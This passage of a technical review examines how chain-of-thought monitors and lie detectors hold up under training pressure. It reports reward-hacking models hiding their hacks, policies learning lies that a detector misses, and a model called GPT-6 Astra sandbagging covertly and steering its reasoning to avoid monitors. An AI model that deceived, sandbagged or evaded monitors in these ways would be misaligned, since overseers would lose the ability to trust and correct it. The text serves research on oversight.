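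Unflagged hacks became rarer mainly because the model hacked less. The researchers distinguish between revelation, where the model behaves as before but its reasoning now exposes what it is doing, and replacement, where both its reasoning and its behaviour change. To separate the two, they had one version of the model write code from another version's chain of thought. Most of the gain in correct solutions came from the new reasoning. The original obfuscating model also tended to write correct code when given that reasoning. The monitor's higher recall on the remaining hacks suggests that some revelation occurred too.

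The customer-support model improved more. In this paper's reproduction, it denied known defects in 55.6% of cases before repair, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After training with the constraint, it denied defects in 24.5% of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Training without the constraint eliminated the denials, so there were no deceptive responses left for measuring recall.

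Researchers had deliberately trained all of these models to lose their monitorability. The paper leaves open whether the repair would work on failures that arise on their own in stronger models, and whether a repaired model would stay monitorable if a developer put a monitor back into the reward. Without a test of the second question, a developer can't assume that the repair restores the amount of pressure the monitor can withstand.

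It can also be hard to tell whether training has made a model easier to monitor. Many evaluations add something to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the addition influenced the model's answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model might have given the same answer without the addition. The relevant measure is the monitor's recall on answers that the addition caused, which generally can't be measured directly.

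They show that it can be bounded, however. Let T be the share of suggested answers that the monitor flags when the suggestion is present, and R the smallest share of those answers that the suggestion must have caused. Then

$$\max\left(0, \frac{T+R-1}{R}\right) \le \text{causal recall} \le \min\left(1, \frac{T}{R}\right).$$

Suppose a model gives a certain answer 40% of the time without a suggestion and 80% of the time with it. The suggestion must account for at least half of the answers given with it, so R is 0.5. If the monitor flags 60% of the answers given with the suggestion, its recall on those the suggestion caused could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The metric Guan and colleagues introduced for these evaluations uses the upper bound, which is 100% here.

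Fu and colleagues trained several models to describe how such additions affected their answers. In two of their three methods, a copy of the model with extra instructions provided the examples or guidance. The third was reinforcement learning with language models as judges. All three methods generally improved scores based on either bound. But for one 4-billion-parameter model on logic problems with a suggested answer, the score based on the upper bound rose by about 12 points while the score based on the lower bound fell by about 6. These results can't show whether the monitor got better or worse at detecting the suggestion's influence.

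## Training with lie detectors of varying accuracy

Baker and colleagues trained against a monitor of fixed accuracy, so their experiment can't show how much a more accurate one would have helped. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied a lie detector's recall while keeping the rest of the training the same. They also varied the training algorithm and the strength of the KL penalty. Some of the models were mostly honest, while others lied in more than 85% of their answers and rarely triggered the detector.

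### How the detector influences training

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 simulated conversations. Each conversation contains background facts for an AI assistant, including something it has a reason to hide, followed by a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it, so labeling an answer doesn't require guessing what the model believes.

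The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model. The researchers fitted it to 5% of the dataset and varied its recall by moving the threshold. The probe catches roughly 68% of the lies when the threshold is set to flag about 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when it is set to flag 1%. Catching more than 99% means flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

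This detector is never part of the reward directly. It acts earlier, when the developer labels which answer in each pair is better. Cundy and Gleave imagine a developer with cheap labellers, who tend to prefer a lie if nothing warns them about it, and expensive labellers, who prefer the truth. The detector sends suspicious answers to the expensive labellers. The researchers simulated both groups by assigning a reward of 2 to a lie the detector misses, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie it catches. The probability that the lie wins the comparison is then

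$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}},$$

which is 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a caught one. (The paper prints 5% for a caught lie, but its own formula gives 12%.)

For reinforcement learning, a reward model learns from these labels and then scores the policy's answers. The detector's blind spots can affect the policy through the reward model, even though the detector scores none of the policy's answers during training. After training, GPT-4o judges whether the policy's answers to held-out questions are deceptive. Its judgments agreed with human labels 91% of the time and had no influence on training.

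### When lying should pay

Suppose the detector has recall r, and a policy lies without any regard for which lies the detector catches. The average reward for a lie is

$$-1 \times r + 2 \times (1 - r) = 2 - 3r.$$

When Cundy and Gleave trained policies with reinforcement learning, the deception rate exceeded 85% once the detector's recall fell below about 70–75%. The rewards should still favor honesty at 70% recall, where a lie earns −0.1 on average and a truthful answer earns 1. Lying earns more on average only if recall is below one third.

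The calculation goes wrong because it averages over all lies, while a policy can learn to favor the lies the detector misses. At 70% recall, 30% of the lies in the dataset earn a reward of 2, twice the reward for the truth. Lying becomes worthwhile once at least two of the policy's lies pass for every one the detector catches. With recall r, the odds of passing start at (1 − r)/r, so they must rise by a factor of 2r/(1 − r) to reach 2 to 1.

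| Recall on the dataset's lies | Average reward for an indiscriminate lie | Increase in the odds of passing needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | None |
| 33% | 1.0 | None |
| 70% | −0.1 | 4.7 times |
| 90% | −0.7 | 18 times |
| 99% | −0.97 | 198 times |

These figures illustrate why a better detector makes selective lying harder to learn, but we can't use them to predict the recall at which a real policy becomes deceptive. That threshold also depends on how well the reward model has learned which lies evade the detector, and on whether the policy finds those lies during training.

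The one-third figure does apply to random spot checks, because there is no pattern for the policy to learn. If expensive labellers review a random 40% of answers, lying earns 0.8 on average no matter how the policy words its lies. Cundy and Gleave calculate the labelling costs for 120,000 responses, half of them lies. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would require 54,600 expensive labels, including those used to train it. Randomly checking just over a third of the responses would require about 40,000.

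Developers have more reason to use the detector when lies are rare. If one response in ten is a lie, a rougher detector fitted to 300 examples needs about 18,000 expensive labels. Assigning that many labels at random would cover only 15% of responses, so lying would earn the model more reward than honesty. Cundy and Gleave expect developers to adopt procedures like this one to save money, even though the highest-reward policy under it is still to lie without triggering the detector.

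### Exploration

The policies that lied so often were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that draws a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Cundy and Gleave drew eight answers per prompt. If one of the eight is a lie that the reward model scores highly, the update makes similar lies more likely in later groups.

DPO trains only on the labelled pairs, not on answers the policy generates during training, so it has no such loop. With the same labels, DPO policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic recall, and the rate rose gradually as recall fell.

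Labellers prefer the lie in 73% of comparisons when the detector misses it and in 12% when the detector catches it. At 70% recall, they therefore prefer the lie about 30% of the time (0.3 × 73% + 0.7 × 12% ≈ 30%), and a policy that copied their preferences would lie about that often. DPO policies stayed fairly close to the labellers' rate as recall varied, which suggests that they learned how often labellers prefer lies but not which lies the detector misses. GRPO policies, by contrast, learned to exploit the difference between missed and caught lies.

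Limited exploration does not make DPO safe in general, since Rafailov and colleagues found that it overoptimizes too. Cundy and Gleave also acknowledge that methods like DPO usually perform somewhat worse than methods that train on the model's own answers, so a developer who chooses DPO to protect the detector may have to accept a less capable model.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the detector recall below which GRPO policies turn from honest to deceptive. The main text gives about 70% in one passage and 75% in another, while an appendix gives about 60%. The same appendix tests a stronger reward model, which learns directly whether the detector caught each lie instead of inferring it from the labellers' choices. With this reward model, policies became honest only above about 75% recall. A detector accurate enough for one reward model may therefore be inadequate for a stronger one.

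Deception also rose abruptly as the detector's recall fell. With the stronger reward model, lowering recall from 88% to 70% raised the policy's deception rate from about 25% to about 90%. Over the same range, the share of lies missed by the detector that the reward model recognized rose much less, from about 35% to about 55%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this improvement alone can explain such a large rise in lying.

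### The KL penalty

The reference model for the KL penalty was the starting model after fine-tuning on the answers labellers preferred. The penalty's weight, β, was 0.1 by default. Cundy and Gleave repeated the GRPO training with other values of β, using two detectors, with recall of about 68% and about 91%.

With the weaker detector, the deception rate depended largely on the penalty, β. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and the deception rate fell towards zero as β increased. The penalty had much less effect with the stronger detector, which the researchers think is because the reward model had too few examples of missed lies to learn what they had in common. With DPO and a detector of about 90% recall, the deception rate stayed below 10% even at very low β.

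A weak penalty was therefore dangerous mainly when combined with GRPO and a detector that missed many lies. Any estimate of how much optimization pressure the detector can withstand is misleading unless it specifies the algorithm and the detector's recall. Because the sweep varied β, it doesn't give a limit in nats.

At β = 0.001, every answer followed the same template with a few details filled in, which anyone reading the outputs would notice. At the default β, the answers were varied and fluent, so a developer can't count on evasive policies looking broken.

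Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors with more than 90% recall on the relevant kind of data, favouring methods that explore less, and keeping the policy close to a trusted, honest reference model. They also advise developers to hold back another monitor to check whether the policy has adapted to the one used for labelling. Keeping the policy close to the reference model may be hard in practice, because developers of reasoning models have been using ever weaker KL penalties.

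### Lowering the threshold afterwards

Cundy and Gleave also looked at 100 answers from a GRPO policy trained with a 57%-recall detector. The policy lied in 93 of them, and almost all its answers scored below the labelling threshold. But many scored well above typical truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the lies.

When a developer lowers the detector's threshold, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how often the policy lies. Suppose the lower threshold catches 60% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of truthful answers. Among 1,000 answers from a policy that lies 93% of the time, it would flag 558 lies and 7 truthful answers. If the policy lied 15% of the time, as one of the DPO policies did, it would flag 90 lies and 85 truthful answers. A developer who doesn't know how often the policy lies can't tell which case applies, and would need independently labelled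 answers to choose a threshold.

The detector can recognize a lie in different wordings. When the researchers rewrote one lie in casual English, in Russian and as a poem, the detector gave every version a probability above 0.999 of being deceptive. But it gave only 0.07 to a version they had worded by hand to fool it. It also gave low scores to a GRPO policy's answers to the same question, including one that was mostly accurate and one that was a direct lie.

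### Larger models and a stricter judge

The original experiments used one dataset, simulated labellers and, for GRPO, models of at most 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models could make detection easier, because probes on their activations were more accurate, but their reward models might also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

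*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. Cundy and Gleave are among its authors, so it is not an independent replication. The study used a variant of GRPO and continually adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near 0.15.

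The main pattern held up. Policies were mostly honest when recall was high and became more deceptive as it fell, although the decline was shallower than in the original experiment. With a detector of 99% recall, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the largest one, which the team could afford to train only once. (They counted a lie as undetected if it scored below 0.999, a stricter threshold than the one used for labelling at 99% recall, so the labelling detector might have flagged some of these lies.)

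This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that detectors on larger models can withstand more pressure. The smallest models lied in about 80% of answers before this training, and the largest in under 20%. Across the experiments, two things predicted the final rate of undetected lies about equally well: how often the reference model already told such lies, and how strongly the reward model favoured them. When the detector's recall was 80% or below, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that larger models' greater initial honesty outweighed this effect, though they call the causal evidence suggestive.

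The divergence of 0.15 is probably an average per token. In one 8-billion-parameter run with about 70% recall, the deception rate rose from 47% in the reference model to 74% in the trained policy. That change alone requires a divergence of at least 0.15 nats per answer, and the changes in wording that also took place would push the total higher. If the figure is per token, the divergence over a 100-token answer is 15 nats, far too much for a KL budget to guarantee anything useful.

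Hollinsworth and colleagues also repeated the Llama runs with a fixed penalty weight. The divergence then varied considerably between model sizes, but the rates of undetected lying were close to those in the main runs. Within the range they tested, a policy's divergence would have been a poor predictor of how often it evaded the detector.

The replication also raises doubts about the gold measure. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the original GPT-4o judge prompt with a stricter one that instructs the judge to count misleading omissions.

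| 8-billion-parameter model | Deceptive, original judge prompt | Deceptive, stricter judge prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5% | 30% |
| Reference model | 39% | 47% |
| Trained policy, about 70% recall | 57.5% | 74% |

A person who reviewed the disagreements without knowing either verdict sided with the stricter judge on 28 of the 33 answers from the trained policy. The original judge missed many answers that played down a problem or changed the subject. The gap between the judges more than doubled after training, even though neither judge was part of the reward. The deception rates in the 2025 experiment may therefore be too low, especially for the policies that learned to evade the detector.

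Hollinsworth and colleagues tried the remedy Nanda suggested, fitting a new probe after training. They refitted the detector to the trained policies' activations using the original labelled examples, but the rate of undetected lies barely changed in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. They did not add examples of the lies that the trained policies had learned to tell, so refitting with those might still work.

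### Lies unlike the training examples

The recommendation of at least 90% recall assumes developers can measure recall on the lies that matter. In the main experiments, the detector's training examples came from the same dataset as the preference pairs, but developers will often have to train a detector on one kind of deception and use it on another.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested detectors fitted to two other collections of true and false statements. They set each detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of the lies in DolusChat, then measured how many truthful answers it flagged. For Llama models, the false-positive rate rose from 0.3% with the original detector to between 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen models, it rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%. The policies were about as honest as before, but the developer would have to pay expensive labellers to review a large share of truthful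 answers.

The developer could instead reject every flagged answer without review. Cundy and Gleave found early signs that deception rises again under this policy when recall exceeds 90% and false positives are common. They suspected that the wrongly rejected answers gave the reward model extra information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this effect, even with a detector that flagged about half of truthful answers. Automatic rejection therefore looks more promising than it did in 2025, at least on this dataset.

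The most worrying result is that the detector rarely caught lies that models told without being instructed to. When Hollinsworth and colleagues had models write their own deceptive answers, the prompt usually included an instruction to deceive, but some models deceived without one. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. At 9% recall, lying indiscriminately would yield an average reward of 1.73 under the original rewards, so a policy wouldn't need to search for lies the detector misses.

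These numbers come from a few hundred examples, and many of the missed lies were subtle. Some misled by omission or euphemism, and several revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't regard the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. A monitor that reads the text might do better, because in DolusChat the background facts are always enough to identify the lie. Neither experiment replaced the detector with such a monitor.

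## Tracking the detection rate with independent checks

Holding back a second monitor, as Cundy and Gleave advise, is one way to check on the first. A more direct approach is to measure the first monitor's recall during training, using cases whose truth the developer knows by other means. Baker and colleagues could do this because they had a way of undoing the edits to the tests. In general, the procedure has five steps:

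1. Freeze the monitor, including its prompt and the exact text or activations it receives. Choose a threshold using honest responses from the starting model, for example so that it flags 2% of them, and keep it fixed.
2. Choose a way to tell which responses are bad without using the monitor. Withheld tests work for some coding tasks. Other tasks need human reviewers or planted cases, in which the developer instructs a model to misbehave.
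3. At each checkpoint, draw new responses from the current policy. Measure recall on the bad ones, the false-positive rate on the rest, and the share of all responses that are bad and unflagged.
4. Plot these rates against the optimization pressure so far, such as the KL divergence per response, with a separate line for each training run.
5. Stop when the results meet a condition written down before training, and go back to the last checkpoint that passed.

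The detection rate has to be measured on new responses. A frozen monitor that reads only text gives the same text nearly the same score every time, so rerunning it on hacks from the start of training can't reveal a decline. A probe's score on old text can change because the model's activations change, but testing on old text would still miss a policy that has learned to write different text.

Saving the raw scores also helps. If recall falls at the original threshold, the developer can use them to check whether a new threshold, set on the current policy's honest responses, would restore it.

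### How many known cases it takes

If a monitor's measured recall is r on n known cases, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

At 90% recall and 100 cases, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the true recall is probably between about 84% and 96%. When the developer compares two checkpoints with 100 cases each, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, and chance alone could explain a drop of up to about 8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, the developer needs about 200 cases per checkpoint. Having the same chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes nearly 700 per checkpoint.

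The formula gives an error of zero when the monitor catches every case, which is obviously too optimistic. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If there are no misses in 300 cases, the miss rate is below about 1%, but if there are none in only 30 cases, it could be almost 10%.

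Both calculations assume that the cases are independent, but hacks often aren't. Suppose 300 hacks come from 30 tasks, ten from each, and the monitor catches either all ten from a task or none. The developer then has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 10% instead of 1%.

The sample size also determines whether a stopping rule is usable. Suppose the developer will continue only if it can be 95% confident that recall is above 80%. With 100 known cases, the monitor must catch at least 87. Even if its true recall stays at 90%, it will fall short at about one checkpoint in eight, so the chance of at least one false stop in ten checkpoints is about 73%. With 300 cases, the monitor must catch 252, and that chance drops below 1%. A developer with only 100 cases will be tempted to overrule the first failure as bad luck, which defeats the purpose of setting the rule in advance.

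### Why known cases run out

If training works, bad responses become rarer, so the developer has fewer of them to measure recall on. The table assumes 5,000 independently checked responses per checkpoint and a true recall of 90%.

| Share of responses that are bad | Known cases among 5,000 | Standard error of recall | Checks needed for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 0.9 points | 500 |
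| 5% | 250 | 1.9 points | 2,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 4.2 points | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 13 points | 100,000 |

In the last row, even a monitor that caught all five cases could have a true recall as low as 55%.

Checking only the flagged responses would be much less work, but it shows only what share of the flags are correct, not how many bad responses the monitor missed. Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 responses, and reviewers confirm that 900 of those are bad. They then check 3,000 of the unflagged responses at random and find three bad ones. Applying that rate to all 99,000 unflagged responses suggests 99 misses and a recall of 90%. But a count of three is so small that the true recall could be anywhere from about 76% to 98%. Confirming more flags wouldn't narrow this range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of misses.

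When bad responses are very rare, the developer can instead put an upper bound on the rate of unflagged misbehaviour, which doesn't require any known cases. If a check of 5,000 responses finds no unflagged misbehaviour, the bound is 0.06%, though it is reliable only if the check rarely misses misbehaviour.

Known cases can also run out because the misbehaviour has taken a form that the check doesn't detect. Either way, the developer finds fewer bad responses, so the stopping rule should specify what to do when there are too few cases to measure recall. The developer shouldn't carry forward the last reliable figure, because it was measured on an earlier policy.

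### Nine runs with a behavioural check

Zhou and Tao give a small example of a behavioural check. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple programming problems, each with one test shown to the model and two withheld. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a withheld one. The easiest hack was to write the visible test's expected answer directly into the code.

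They first trained a model with no monitor in the reward and collected 128 hacks and 128 solutions that passed all the tests. They used these to screen four monitors. To qualify, a monitor needed an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.65, with a confidence interval entirely above 0.50, the value for random guessing.

- A probe on the model's activations, fitted to examples from this same task, scored 0.775.
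- SCL, their monitor for how early the reasoning settles on an answer, scored 0.751. It cuts the reasoning off at five points, has the model answer from each partial version, and compares those answers with the final one. An early match is suspicious here because a hard-coded answer requires no working out.
- A cheaper version, Cut, uses only the first quarter of the reasoning and scored 0.732.
- A language model that read the problem, the reasoning and the code scored 0.505 and failed. It was highly suspicious of nearly everything, with an average of 0.96 for hacks and 0.95 for the other solutions.

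The three that passed were fairly weak. If their scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an area of 0.73 to 0.78 would mean they catch only about 22% to 28% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate.

Each of the three then became part of the reward in three 120-step training runs that differed only in random seed. The table shows the results for 128 responses from the end of each run. The last column gives the median score for early commitment to an answer, which Zhou and Tao measured for every run, including those trained with the probe.

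| Monitor in the reward | Hacks in each run | Solutions passing all tests | Median early-commitment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 98% | 0% | 1 |
| Probe | 95%, 97%, 96% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 1 in all three |
| SCL | 16%, 94%, 88% | 42%, 1%, 3% | 0 in all three |
| Cut | 93%, 13%, 9% | 1%, 30%, 34% | 0 in all three |

Across the six runs trained against SCL or Cut, the hacking share ranged from 9% to 94%, but the median score was zero in every run. In the runs that hacked heavily, the reasoning had shifted to generic planning, and the model chose the hard-coded answer after the points the monitor checked.

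Average suspicion scores were no more informative. Under SCL, they were between 0.014 and 0.019 in all three runs. Under Cut, the run with 93% hacking averaged 0.020, while the two with far less hacking averaged 0.127 and 0.154. A developer who kept the Cut run with the lowest average would have chosen the one with the most hacking.

The zeros partly result from how the penalty worked. It applied only to responses that settled on an answer earlier than the average for the same prompt, so training always favoured settling later and never set a target level. But the penalty doesn't explain why runs with a median of zero behaved so differently. The withheld tests separated the runs easily, because with 128 responses the standard error on a hacking share of 9% or 94% is less than 3 points.

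The same sample would have been too small for tracking recall. The run with the least hacking had only 12 hacks.

The three runs with less hacking may not have been safe either. Zhou and Tao call them "mixed" because the share of solutions passing the withheld tests had not collapsed by step 120. In one SCL run the collapse began at step 40, and in another at step 96. If training had stopped at step 90, the second run would also have looked mixed.

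### The probe that read the wrong position

The probe failed for a simpler reason. During screening, Zhou and Tao applied it at the end of the model's code. During training, the software added a short exchange in which the model affirmed that it had answered truthfully, then applied the probe at the end of that exchange. There, the probe's score was around one in a billion from the first recorded step onwards. This gave the policy almost nothing to respond to, so these runs were close to having no monitor.

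They therefore don't show that training against a working probe fails, but they do show why the first step of the procedure has to fix where the monitor reads as well as its weights and threshold. A developer could catch this error by running the monitor on a few dozen labelled responses, exactly as training will apply it, and comparing the scores with those from the screening. If they don't match, something in the set-up has changed.

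The study can't rank the monitors because it has only three runs for each. Even three failures for one monitor and none for another would give a p-value of 0.1. All the runs used one model, one dataset and a very weak KL penalty. One further Cut run, which the researchers discarded, degenerated until it passed no visible tests. The researchers didn't keep the early-commitment scores from each training step, so nobody can tell when the scores stopped tracking the hacking. The nine runs show that a low score can accompany either outcome, but they are far too few to estimate how often each occurs.

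### How a check loses independence

A check can lose its independence even if nobody adds it to the reward.

Measured recall can overstate true recall when the check and the monitor miss the same hacks. Suppose a policy produces 100 hacks. The monitor catches 60, and the check finds those 60 plus 20 that the monitor missed. Measured recall is 60 out of 80, or 75%, although true recall is 60%. Now suppose training removes most of the hacks that either can detect. Of the next 100 hacks, the check finds 10 and the monitor catches 9 of those, while the other 90 escape both. Measured recall rises to 90% while true recall falls to 9%.

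A check is most likely to share the monitor's blind spots when it is another language model reading the same text. Wong and colleagues found that judges left out of training lost much of their accuracy along with the judge used in the reward. Withheld tests run the code instead of reading it, so they share fewer of a language model's blind spots, but they have others. Zhou and Tao point out that a comprehensive enough hard-coded program could pass all three of a problem's tests, and their label would count it as honest.

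The check also loses its independence if the developer uses its results to choose a checkpoint. Suppose the monitor's true recall is 90% at each of 20 checkpoints, and the developer measures it on 100 new cases each time. The highest of the 20 measurements will be about 95% on average, so a developer who releases that checkpoint and reports its score will overstate recall by about 5 points. Using the same 100 cases at every checkpoint makes the results easier to compare, but if the developer also adjusts the training to improve recall on those cases, the results no longer indicate recall on other cases.

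The stopping rule uses the check to choose a model, so under a strict definition the check is no longer independent. Writing the rule in advance limits the resulting bias, because the check can then select only a stopping point. After the choice is final, the developer can get an unbiased figure by measuring recall on cases that nobody has used. If that result is bad and the developer resumes training, the next final measurement needs another unused set.

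Planted cases cause a different problem, because a model that is instructed to misbehave may misbehave differently from one that learned to during training. Zhou and Tao cite a 2026 study by Lichen Li and colleagues that found that monitors trained on prompted hacks may miss hacks that arise through reinforcement learning. The lie detector that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested had the same weakness. It worked well on instructed lies but caught fewer than one in ten spontaneous ones.

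Planted cases are still useful for finding faults. If a monitor misses instructed hacks that are easy to spot, it is clearly faulty. But high recall on planted cases is weak evidence of high recall on real ones, and the confidence interval doesn't account for the difference between the two. A developer with 10,000 planted cases could estimate recall with a standard error of 0.3 points and still be 80 points off the recall on real hacks.

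### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of checks for tracking whole models in this way. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarizes the results for 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. The evaluations fall into three types, which differ in how they establish the truth.

Intervention evaluations, the kind Fu and colleagues examined, test whether the monitor can tell if a hint or other addition to the prompt influenced the answer. Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and test whether the monitor can tell if the model took the necessary steps. Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the code cheats.

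The summary score, g-mean², is recall multiplied by the share of honest responses left unflagged. Guan and colleagues use it in place of accuracy. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that flips a coin averages 0.25. The score is convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't show which kind of error has increased. A monitor with 90% recall that wrongly flags 40% of honest responses scores 0.54, and so does one with 60% recall that wrongly flags 10%.

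OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and outputs in almost every setting, and longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor. At the same level of capability, a small model that reasoned at length could be easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. OpenAI calls the extra compute this requires a "monitorability tax". Asking a model a follow-up question about its behaviour and reading its new reasoning also improved monitoring.

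The result closest to a tracking curve comes from two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, where monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. This is reassuring about ordinary training at that scale, but two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI cautions that much larger runs could have a different effect. OpenAI has committed not to directly optimize the chains of thought of its frontier models. The curves are therefore better read as a control, showing how monitorability changes when no monitor is in the reward, than as a measurement of how much pressure a monitor can withstand.

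In August 2026, researchers who had worked with the publicly released part of the suite published a critique of it. Their first concern was sample size, because an intervention evaluation can use only the questions where the hint clearly changes the model's answers. In their tests on three openly available models, 19% to 24% of 90 competition mathematics problems qualified, as did 3% to 5% of 500 easier ones. The qualifying questions also differed between models, so two scores on the same evaluation may be based on different questions. Comparisons of checkpoints would have the same problem, since training can change which hints work.

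Process evaluations also can't measure false positives, only recall, because they count only correct solutions. They leave out wrong answers, which don't show whether the model tried the expected method.

The critics consider outcome-property evaluations the most useful for safety, but they found problems with the labels in one. This evaluation uses coding tasks that should be impossible without cheating, for example by requiring a program far shorter than a known solution, and counts every solution that passes the tests as a hack. One task had a 1,317-character reference solution and a 96-character limit, but a model met the limit honestly with a working 93-character program. In other cases the limit was so absurd that the model treated it as a typo and changed it, which is arguably a different failing from cheating. On the tasks with length limits, a stricter definition of a hack raised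 the monitor's score by about 17 points.

That is a large change from relabelling alone, and it rests on few cases. Only 24 of 250 attempts at the standard version of the length task passed all the tests. With 24 cases and 50% recall, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. If the monitor's score fell between two checkpoints, a developer would have to rule out both chance and a change in how many "hacks" were really honest solutions.

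OpenAI acknowledges some of these limits. Its tests may be unrealistic, models may recognize them, and as models become better behaved there will be fewer bad cases to measure. Evaluations of harmless behaviour would still work then, but OpenAI doesn't know how well they predict real failures.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what appears there. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned and less likely to violate safety and security restrictions.

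OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, both when the monitor read only the chain of thought and when it read everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and outputs.

Most of the decline in the chain-of-thought results came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, which was sometimes almost empty and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Among longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in several environments. It remained in two, one about destructive actions and one about whether a patient's opinion swayed the answer to a health question. There, the prompt changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a plausible independent justification.

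Several of the smaller differences were not real changes in monitorability. In a test of whether the model asks for permission before acting, Astra scored higher on actions at medium reasoning effort mostly because the monitor missed two cases for Sol. Many errors in the same test were disagreements between the monitor and the grader that supplied the true labels. On the impossible coding tasks, Sol scored lower partly because the monitor rated honest solutions as suspicious. In a test that instructed the models to leak confidential figures, Astra's actions were easier to catch only because it hid the leak less well.

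OpenAI leaves out an outcome-property result when it has fewer than three positive cases. Three cases are very few for estimating a detection rate, because a monitor that catches all three could still have a true recall of 37%.

OpenAI also tested Astra with instructions to misbehave, and detection depended heavily on the details of those instructions. In one test, the prompt told the model to attack a decoy system. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. Its recall dropped substantially when the prompt said that a monitor was reading the reasoning, even though the prompt didn't ask the model to hide anything. A monitor that also saw the model's actions still caught every attack. A developer who planted cases using only the first prompt would have measured 100% recall for the chain-of-thought monitor.

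Sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, was harder to detect. OpenAI told both models to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. The chain-of-thought monitor's recall on those questions was nearly 100% for Sol but below 11% for Astra, and it was zero for Astra on a software engineering test. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring system caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions, even though it saw the whole record. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

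Astra could also lower its own score on a monitorability evaluation. The monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's hacks when the prompt asked it to be less monitorable than when the prompt asked it to be more monitorable. For Sol, the share was about the same under both prompts. Tracking a detection rate assumes that the model behaves the same way in the measured cases as it does elsewhere, and this result makes that assumption less reliable.

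As an early warning of such problems, OpenAI had proposed measuring how well a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that no frontier model it tested succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. Six months later, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These three figures are directly comparable with each other, but not with the March figure, which covers all lengths. The UK's AI Security Institute also found a large increase in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

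The increase was unexpected because OpenAI had earlier found that control over the chain of thought fell more than tenfold as a 7-billion-parameter model underwent reinforcement learning.

There are good reasons not to treat Astra as proof that monitoring has failed. Most of the worst results came from telling the model to evade detection. When OpenAI told it to secretly solve mathematics problems during other work, and it needed written reasoning to solve them, a monitor that read everything always noticed. The comparison is also between two finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't show how monitorability changed with optimization pressure during training.

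OpenAI says it will not accept degradation beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment generalizes. It also says it will share more about its approach in the coming months. To use such a limit as a stopping rule, a developer would have to state, before training starts, the detection rate and the kind and number of cases.

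## Estimating the turning point before training

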